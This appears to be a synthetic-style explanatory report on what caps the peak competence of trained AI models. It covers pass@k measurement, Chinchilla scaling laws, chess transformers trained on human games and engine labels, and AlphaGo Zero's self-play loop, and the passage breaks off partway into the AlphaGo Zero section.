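# What limits the peak competence of trained AI models: data, objective, architecture or intrinsic drive

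## What a ceiling on competence is, and the four things said to set it

Peak competence is the best performance a trained AI model can reach on a task, as opposed to its average performance. Training tends to improve a model quickly at first and then more and more slowly, until its performance settles near a ceiling. For a chess program, the ceiling is some playing strength; for a language model, it may be some share of mathematics problems solved. Researchers disagree about whether the ceiling is set by the data the model learned from, the objective it was trained on, the architecture of its network, or the lack of a built-in drive such as curiosity. Each explanation points to a different remedy, but the explanations are hard to tell apart because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these respects at once.

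### How a model acquires skill

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and they start out random. Training runs the network on an example, scores its output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Over an enormous number of examples, these small shifts add up to a skill that nobody programmed.

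The examples are the data. Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the range and relative frequency of the examples make up the training distribution. (If the model also learns from its own output, as a program does when it plays chess against itself, those examples belong to the distribution too.)

The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Language models are first trained to predict the next token. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The model at the end of this phase is called a base model. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score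 called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The architecture is the structure of the network: its layers, how they connect and what they can compute. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which each position in a text can draw on all the earlier ones. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens, this is about 6 × N × D. Although compute is not one of the four candidates, it limits what anyone can observe of them, because a run that ended when the money ran out may have been far below its ceiling.

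### Three readings of "peak"

A model's best performance may mean the best of many attempts. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem nine times and solve it on the tenth. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

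Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts at a problem all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.076, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Its pass@256 is this high because the 1% chance applies to every problem. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is still 1%.

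Nobody knows p in advance, so pass@k has to be estimated from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain no correct one. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing Python, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Later models have scored far higher, but one comparison in the paper is still useful. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% with a single sample and 77.5% when the test programs could pick out a correct answer from 100. It solved only 44.5% when the choice among the 100 was based on the model's own confidence in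 each. The difference between 44.5% and 77.5% is competence that the model has but cannot use unless something outside it can recognise a right answer.

According to *AGPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, recent work widely uses pass@k at a large k to measure a model's capability boundary. But if a model has any chance of solving a problem, its pass@k on that problem approaches 100% as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can mislead, using a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A base-level model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Blind guessing among 30 values would solve 99.9% of them within 256 attempts, so the perfect score is no evidence of reasoning. The paper proposes an alternative, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems a model solves in at least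 a fraction τ of its attempts. A model that is right half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. With more attempts, the first model's pass@k climbs toward 100% while the second's stays at 50%. At τ = 0.8, however, the first model's Cover@τ is zero and the second's is still 50%. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and the weight shifts toward τ = 0 as k grows.

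*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that further training can move a model's single-attempt and many-attempt scores in opposite directions. This causes much of the dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

"Peak" can also mean the best result a model gives under good prompting or tuning, with its parameters fixed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, answered 16.6% of the questions in a general-knowledge test with no worked examples, 31.5% with five and 35.5% with 64. Gopher, an older DeepMind model, did worse in every matched condition but reached 28.2% with 64 examples. An evaluator who gave Gopher 64 examples and Chinchilla none would therefore have ranked them the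 wrong way round. More examples don't always help, and on a second trivia test Chinchilla scored slightly higher with five than with 64. Sampling settings matter too. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools during a task, also affects the result.

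The remaining sense, and the only one that is strictly a ceiling, is the level that performance approaches as training continues. A change to the training recipe raises the ceiling if it lifts the level finally reached, and improves efficiency if the model reaches the same level with less data, compute or sampling. The rest of this report relies on this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the two goals as "frequently conflated".

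Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, gave each its own number. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, tracked its average success rate R on 1,000 problems that they had held back, and fitted an S-shaped curve to R against compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises, so C_mid and B describe efficiency. Short experiments can mislead because a recipe with a lower ceiling can lead early on. Suppose two invented recipes both start at 0.30 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1 unit of compute, and the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 4 units. After 2 units the first recipe leads 0.43 to 0.40, but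 after 16 units it trails 0.49 to 0.54.

In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, Khatri and colleagues found that most of the recipe changes researchers work on, such as the order of the problems or the way rewards are normalised, mainly affected efficiency, though some affected the ceiling. The most instructive of these was close to a bug fix. The software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Data, reward and network design stayed the same. A plateau can therefore have a cause outside the four candidates, and experimenters should rule out faults of this kind before blaming one of them.

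A fitted ceiling is also very often an extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only in a late phase of training that most runs lack the compute to reach. The paper compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both fit the observed data almost perfectly. The second law must eventually fail because a success rate cannot pass 100%, but within the range they can observe, most laboratories cannot tell from the data whether a plateau lies ahead or where it would be.

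### A formula for the limit

For next-token prediction there is an older and better-studied formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final loss L as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (A and B have nothing to do with the A and B of the S-shaped curve.) E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is not fully predictable, since a writer could have chosen another word, and no model can get below that uncertainty. The size term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters. The data term B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens.

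A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, has a size term of about 0.08 regardless of its data. Trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, it has a data term of about 0.16 and a total loss of about 1.94. Trained on 14 billion tokens, a hundredth as many, it has a data term of about 0.59 and a loss of about 2.37. In the second case, doubling the data would cut the loss by about 0.10, while doubling the parameters would cut it by less than 0.02, so anyone experimenting with that model would conclude that data is what matters. If the model instead had 1 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, its size term would be 0.35, twice its data term, and the same experimenter would conclude that size is what matters. The limiting factor therefore depends on the model's current size and amount of training data, and some of the disagreement about ceilings may come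 from people considering models that differ in these respects.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not reproduce these constants when they refit 240 of the original data points, reconstructed from a published figure. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed constants added to the error. Their own fit has, after rounding, E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their unrounded constants, the size term for 70 billion parameters is still 0.08, and the data term is 0.08 for 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.41 for 14 billion. The lesson of the worked example still holds, though the size and data terms are now about equal at 1.4 trillion tokens.

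That balance agrees with the rule that people took from the 2022 work, about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the rule holds despite sizeable errors in the parameter counts used to derive it. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models far past it because small models are cheap to run.

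The formula is less reliable for distant extrapolations such as E, which is the predicted loss at infinite model size and infinite data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates in compute. E also depends on the text used to fit the formula. When *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted it to a different web collection, the constants implied an E of about 1.87. The formula can be used to weigh the amount of data against the size of the network, but not to address the rest of the dispute, because D counts tokens without regard to their quality, the architecture is always a transformer, the objective is always next-token prediction, and there is no term for exploration.

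Lower loss is also not the same as greater skill. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little bearing on any given task. It measures how well a model predicts the text as people wrote it, mistakes included, so a perfect predictor of mediocre chess games would predict mediocre moves. Chen and colleagues found that as Codex models grew, loss fell along a smooth power law while the share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve, so equal reductions in loss came with unequal gains in that share.

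Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test text, and it scored higher on 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. It scored lower on four subjects: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these subject tests have only about a hundred questions, so the differences may be partly noise. Still, loss is a good guide to skill across many tasks and a poor guide to skill at any single task. A stronger objection to loss, that minimising it is the wrong aim, comes up later with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

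### Four answers

James Betker's blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) makes the bluntest case for data. After about a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he wrote that models trained on the same dataset all seemed to converge, with image generators of quite different design producing the same images once they had enough parameters and training time. He inferred that a model's behaviour comes from its dataset and "nothing else", and that architecture and optimiser are means of using compute to approximate that dataset. His evidence comes from his own training runs, and his claim is about the end result of training, not its efficiency.

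Leandro von Werra, a machine-learning researcher, extends the argument to why models are good at some things and bad at others. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* he points out that language models have had their greatest success in software, where people have also left the richest public record, with over a billion code changes a year and the discussion around them. Models lag in science, where researchers have left papers reporting results but very little record of the failed experiments and arguments that led to them. "If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now," he writes. He concedes that reinforcement learning may be the most efficient way to unlock a new ability for the first time, after which distillation, the training of one model on another's output, spreads it with little compute. He also doubts that a model can learn from imitation alone when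 to admit ignorance, since no outside dataset records what that particular model knows.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that imitating humans limits a model's competence. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts that agents will acquire superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". In mathematics, coding and science, they write, "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025). The reasoning is that a model trained to reproduce human output has met its objective once it does so, while a model rewarded for the consequences of its actions has no such stopping point and produces new data at its own level as it improves. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends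 on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton believe the necessary compute, simulated environments and learning algorithms already exist. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company based on this idea, Ineffable Intelligence (*Learning from experience*, 2026).

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the limit is architectural. He argues that a system that generates one token at a time has no internal model of the world with which to predict the results of its actions, and that more text or more parameters won't give it one. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system of separate modules. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, using an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, whereas a language model has to predict every word. A planner then searches for the actions with the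 best predicted outcome. LeCun's position also involves data and training objectives. He argues that text carries far less information about the world than a small child takes in through sight, and his proposed world model has its own training objective.

The last answer comes from research on curiosity and open-endedness. A learner can't learn from a reward for success until it has succeeded at least once. If a game gives a reward only after a hundred correct moves in a row, a beginner who moves at random will in practice never get it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that a learner should also get an intrinsic reward, which depends on its own novelty, surprise or progress rather than its success at the task. In the cases that follow, curiosity means behaviour that such a reward produces. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, in their work on novelty search, also argued that a fixed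 goal can itself be an obstacle, because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it. On this view, a model with a fixed dataset and a fixed target stops improving because nothing makes it look for new problems.

### What a fair test needs

To decide between these answers, an experimenter has to change one factor, hold the others fixed, and find out whether the ceiling changed or only the efficiency. Few experiments do all three. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher came close to doing the first two. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute for both models but gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher. The confounds they list are a better optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and a slightly different mix of sources.

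The result shows which model was more efficient at that budget, not which had the higher ceiling. With the 2022 constants and unlimited text, the formula gives a loss that approaches 1.74 for Gopher and 1.77 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla has the worse limit. It won because Gopher was much further from its own limit at that budget.

The Codex work offers a clearer case of efficiency without a higher ceiling. Chen and colleagues expected a model first trained on general text to end up better at code than one trained from scratch. It ended up no better, but it got there faster. They suspected that their 159 gigabytes of Python had been enough to make the head start irrelevant. If so, the model with the head start might have ended up better had there been less code to train on.

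The length of the runs and the amount of data therefore matter. Final scores from two short runs cannot show whether one recipe is better or only faster, but several points along each training curve sometimes can. Peak competence must also be measured the same way for both models, with the same number of attempts and equal care over prompts and harness.

It is also hard to single out one of the four, because a single change can affect more than one of them. An intrinsic reward changes the objective, but it also changes the training distribution by leading the learner into new situations. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* counts the programs that check a model's answers as a new source of data, on a par with the web, while Silver and Sutton treat learning from such feedback as a matter of experience and reward. An experiment cannot settle which label is right, but experimenters can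 record what they changed, what they left alone, and where performance stopped improving.

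## Chess transformers trained on human games and on engine evaluations

A model's competence at chess can be measured with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. Experimenters also have unusual control over chess data. They can choose how strong the players in it are, or replace the players' moves with the judgements of an engine, a program that searches through possible continuations. Two experiments from 2024 each took one of these approaches. A model trained to imitate weak players became stronger than them, while one trained to imitate a strong engine remained weaker than the engine.

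### Copying weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess website. For each model, they kept only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The model received each game as a string of characters ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" and so on) and learned to predict the next character. It was not given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against weakened settings of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

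The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500 when the sampling temperature was 0.001, at which a model almost always picks its most probable continuation. Elsewhere the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the first of them. The model capped at 1500 did not play above the level of its training data. At higher temperatures, no model beat its cap. All three models had the same network, objective and training length, and differed only in the cap.

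Zhang and colleagues call the effect transcendence and define it as follows. Let f₁ to f_k be the experts whose choices make up the data, let f̂ be the trained model, and let R(f) be the average reward that f earns over a set of test positions. The model transcends its sources if

R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

that is, if it earns more than the best single expert.

A model that imitates a group of experts perfectly cannot outperform the best of them by plain sampling. Prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so if k experts contribute equally, the model gives each move the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

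This argument does not hold when the temperature is lowered, because that changes the probabilities after training. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that in some position the best move has a probability of 0.40 and twelve different errors have 0.05 each. Plain sampling picks the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.16 and each error has 0.0025, so the model picks the best move 84% of the time. As τ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. This amounts to a plurality vote among the experts, which the best move wins with only 40% because the players who make errors make different ones.

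Now suppose the players share a misconception, so that one tempting error has a probability of 0.45, the best move still has 0.40, and the other errors share the remaining 0.15. Plain sampling is right 40% of the time, as before, but a temperature near zero now makes the model play the tempting error almost every time.

The paper proves that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the top choice does. It also proves that a model can outperform a single expert it was trained on, if that expert plays perfectly except for some fraction of moves chosen at random. Given unlimited data and a perfect fit, the ceiling for this kind of imitation is therefore the strength of someone who plays the most popular move in every position. That ceiling depends on which errors the players have in common, and their average rating is a poor guide to it.

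To find out where the extra strength came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move. They compared the moves it played at temperature 0.001 with 100 moves per position sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8%, but by over 5 points in some positions. This uneven gain fits the way weak players tend to lose, by blundering at a decisive moment after a run of reasonable moves.

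Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They measured diversity by the entropy of the players' moves in about 3,000 common positions, on a scale where 0 means that everyone plays the same move and 1 means that all legal moves are equally popular. Entropy fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

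The chess evidence for diversity is a correlation across three datasets, and it covers only positions that recur often, which excludes most of the middlegame. Another possible explanation is that a small network playing without a board cannot play much above 1500, since the first two models stopped at about the same level although their caps were 300 points apart. In that case, the third model would have failed however diverse its data was. The better evidence for diversity comes from a toy classification task in the same paper, where the experimenters set the disagreement between experts directly. The model beat the best expert only when disagreement was high and temperature was low.

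There is also a limit to how well any model can predict human players' moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained Maia-3, a network of 79 million parameters, to predict the moves of Lichess players at every level. It got 57.1% of moves right, compared with 55.7% for an earlier network more than four times its size. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seemed to level off at around 50%, and larger networks helped much less than they did for strong players. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency of weak play. That inconsistency corresponds to the term E in the loss formula, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. This limit need not apply to a model's own playing strength, because much of the unpredictability of weak players comes from scattered errors, which sampling at a low temperature removes.

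### Three ways past the sources, and one left out

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory beyond scattered errors. They replaced chess players with simulated experts who wrote short texts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not have learned the facts elsewhere.

They call what happened in the chess models skill denoising. In their experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered over 80% of questions correctly after training on texts from 100 such experts. The correct answer appears in a fifth of the texts that mention a fact, and with enough experts no single wrong answer appears nearly as often.

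Skill selection works even when the experts share misconceptions, as long as they write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right about their own field and wrong about the other's. If each writes only about their own field, a perfect imitator is right about both, while each expert is right about half. No low temperature is needed. The earlier proof does not apply because it gave every expert the same weight on every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires the average of

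(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions to be positive, where r is an expert's reward on a question and g is the probability that a text about it comes from that expert. In words, the expert who writes more on a question must tend to be the one who knows more about it. In their experiments each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and models still came close to perfect accuracy once there were enough experts who kept closely enough to their own subjects.

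Skill generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could answer, by combining what several of them wrote. Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that require two facts in sequence, where one expert knew the first fact and another knew the second. This proved much harder, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of the questions correctly. A shortcut based on which words tend to occur together would score 20%. More varied phrasing in the training texts raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each step.

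The paper's stated scope excludes skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their chess result as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning. The best-known candidate for discovery in board games is self-play, in which a program generates its own games and can find moves that no human has tried.

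### Copying an engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used 10 million human games from Lichess only as a source of positions. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce.

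They then trained transformers to predict the labels. The network takes a position and a candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal bands of win chance from 0% to 100%. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning, without searching any further ahead. The aim of this distillation was to find out how much of Stockfish's search a network can learn to reproduce in a single pass.

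The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site it reached only 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2713. A tournament among the programs gave them nearly the same ratings, 2299 and 2711. With a gap that large, the model would score less than a tenth of the points in a match against Stockfish.

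The rating against humans is therefore a poor measure of how close the model came to its source. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons why it is so much higher than the rating against programs. Humans resign lost games that a program would play on, the two pools of players hardly mix, and programs are better at punishing the model's occasional tactical blunders. The model also had some help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions, where it tended to drift between winning plans without finishing the game. When it rated each of its top five moves at least 99% likely to win, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

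### What held the student back

Ruoss and colleagues changed one element at a time in a 9-million-parameter model to see what mattered. They trained it on 1 million games and tested it on 1,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move of the solution was right.

| What changed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Prediction target | value of each move 83.3%; value of each position 77.5%; best move only 65.7% |
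| Frequency of positions in training | every distinct position equally often 83.3%; as often as in real games 49.9% |
| Stockfish's time per move | 0.05 s 84.0%; 0.1 s 85.4%; 0.2 s 84.3%; 0.5 s 83.3% |
| Number of layers, at equal parameter count | 2 layers 54.7%; 4 layers 40.5%; 8 layers 79.5%; 16 layers 81.3%; 32 layers 79.5% |
| Architecture | transformer 83.3%; convolutional network 17.3% |

With 1,000 puzzles, differences of about two points could be chance, so giving the teacher ten times as long to search had no clear effect. Label quality therefore probably didn't limit this small student model, though a stronger teacher might still help a larger one.

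Removing duplicate positions from the training data raised the puzzle score from 49.9% to 83.3%, with the same games and the same teacher. Every game starts from the same position and most follow well-known openings, so without this step much of the training is spent on the same few positions. Part of the gain may come from the test, since puzzles rarely resemble openings. The rating of the 9-million-parameter model also fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, and this too suggests that the mix of training positions matters.

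A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so training a model to predict the value of every move gives it about 30 times as many labels as training it to predict the position's value or the best move. Ruoss and colleagues repeated their comparison of these three targets with exactly 40 million labels for each and had the resulting models play one another. Move values no longer had an advantage over position values. The models trained on them finished 252 and 264 Elo points, respectively, above the model trained only on the best move. The number of labels therefore explains the gap between 83.3% for move values and 77.5% for position values, but not why predicting the best move did worst.

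That model had as many labels as the others, but each carried less information. A label that names the best move doesn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would close if the model learned from Stockfish's full ranking of the moves, but they did not test this. In the first comparison, the model that learned move values was slightly behind early in training and ahead at the end, so a shorter run could have led to the wrong ranking of the targets.

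More data and larger networks both helped, and the benefit of each depended on the other. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted: they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. Overfitting stopped with 100,000 games or more, and more games improved the final score at every network size. On the full dataset, increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points in the tournament, and increasing it to 270 million added another 40. None of these three models overfitted. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish or whether closing it would require a different architecture.

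Their own architecture test does little to answer that. The convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, solved only 17.3% of puzzles, but they had barely tuned it and expected a specialised version to do far better. When Monroe and colleagues tested a specialised convolutional network of 195 million parameters from the Leela Chess Zero project, it solved 92.5% of a larger puzzle set by evaluating every legal move. In the depth results, four layers did worse than two, which suggests that single runs at this scale can be unreliable.

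Puzzle accuracy is an imperfect measure of playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes further training of a chess network that plays without search. Tuning the network on puzzles raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points, which corresponds to scoring about 20% against the original network. Reinforcement learning through self-play could also raise puzzle accuracy without any gain in strength. The runs that improved both measures kept the network close to a reference policy while it explored, and their gains in strength were small. The larger gaps in the ChessBench table probably reflect real differences in skill, but a puzzle score that is a few points higher does not necessarily mean stronger play.

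### Networks built for the board

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. Its developers asked how much a transformer gains from a design that suits chess. A transformer needs some encoding of where its tokens are, and encodings from language processing often assume that nearby tokens matter most. But on a chessboard, a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner and can't attack the square beside it.

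Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, made each of the 64 squares a token and compared three position encodings in a network of 6 million parameters. They measured how often the network's first choice matched the move that Leela's search preferred. A plain encoding, which gives each square its own learned label, scored 57.4%. One based on the horizontal and vertical distance between squares scored 58.2%, and one with learned parameters for every pair of squares scored 59.3%. Doubling a network of that size adds about 1.5 points, slightly less than the 1.9 points gained by replacing the plain encoding with the best one.

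Monroe and Chalmers's full-size model, with 243 million parameters, reached 2347 on the ChessBench scale by playing its top move after a single pass. ChessBench's best model scored 2299 and used over 30 times as much computation per move. This comparison is less controlled than the one between encodings because the training data also differed. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million self-play games in which Leela examined about 600 positions for every move, while Ruoss and colleagues used 10 million human games that Stockfish evaluated very quickly.

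The 2026 successor by Monroe and colleagues uses an encoding that changes with the board position, so the connections between squares can differ between an opening and an endgame. In networks of about 4 million parameters, it added 83 Elo points over the plain encoding. A smaller network with the new encoding matched the larger one with the plain encoding, using about 60% of the computation. All these runs were the same length, so they don't show whether the plain encoding would have caught up with more training.

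The newest full-size network, with 191 million parameters, is rated 2374 when it plays its first choice and 2466 when it evaluates every legal move. It was trained to predict distributions over the moves that the search had explored, which is close to what Ruoss and colleagues thought would fix move imitation. The 92-point gap between the two ways of playing is much smaller than the gap of about 250 points that they found, but too much else differs for this to count as a test of their idea.

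Monroe and colleagues also put the new network into the full Leela engine, where the search runs it many thousands of times per game. This version beat the one with the older convolutional network by 112 Elo points. The lead was still 105 points when both had four times as long to search, so more search did not make up for the weaker network, at least over that range. Versions of Leela with the new design have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments, but Stockfish still led the general ratings by 3652 to 3444 on 19 April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

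The new network surpassed the model that generated its training games, but it did not transcend its teacher, which was that model combined with search. The combination plays far better than the network alone. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows the size of the difference in a program trained through self-play on a small budget. With the same parameters, its network was rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A much smaller network distilled from it reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, so it too stayed below its teacher.

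In early trials, Monroe and colleagues found that models trained on games generated by a convolutional network and models trained on games generated by a transformer were almost equally strong. They concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than its architecture.

In ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues tested a Leela network called T82, which scored 2418 without search, against 2299 for their best transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes T82 as a transformer trained by supervised learning on search results from an earlier model, whereas Ruoss and colleagues described it as a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning. If the 2024 description is correct, both networks were transformers that had learned from an engine that uses search, and the gap more likely comes from the chess-specific encoding and the different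 training data than from convolution or reinforcement learning.

### General language models at chess

General language models play much worse than any of these specialised networks. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, received its games as text, like the small models of Zhang and colleagues. Ruoss and colleagues measured its rating at 1755 against programs on Lichess, compared with 2054 for their own 9-million-parameter model in the same pool. They left out GPT-4 because an earlier test had found that it struggled to complete a game without illegal moves. The newer model was therefore worse at chess than the older one, despite being more capable in general. In April 2026 *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* still described language models as struggling at the game.

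The rating of 1755 shows that a model can get past beginner level by learning from game text, without a board or a search. It does not show how much of that skill came from the network's size and how much from the chess games in its training text. The comparison of specialist and general models covers this question further, using GPT-4's chess data. A larger network does not always do better. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, GPT-3.5, listed at 175 billion parameters, predicted 53.7% of human moves correctly, while the smallest version of their Maia-3, with 5 million parameters, predicted 55.4%.

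## AlphaGo Zero: human games against self-play with the same network

The chess networks that learned from an engine all stayed weaker than the engine, which did not improve while they trained. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, learned from a teacher that improved along with it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program whose training began with human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and trained without human games.

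In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran two comparisons that bear directly on what limits a model's peak competence. They trained the same network separately on human games and on self-play, and they trained four different networks on the same games.

### How the training loop works

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes the current position and the seven before it as input. It outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that estimates the result for the player to move. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

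To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, a simulation takes the move a with the highest Q(a) + U(a), where

U(a) = k × p(a) × √N_total / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. N(a) is the number of those simulations, N_total is the total for all moves, and k is a constant. U is large for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. As N(a) grows, U shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move on the path to that position.

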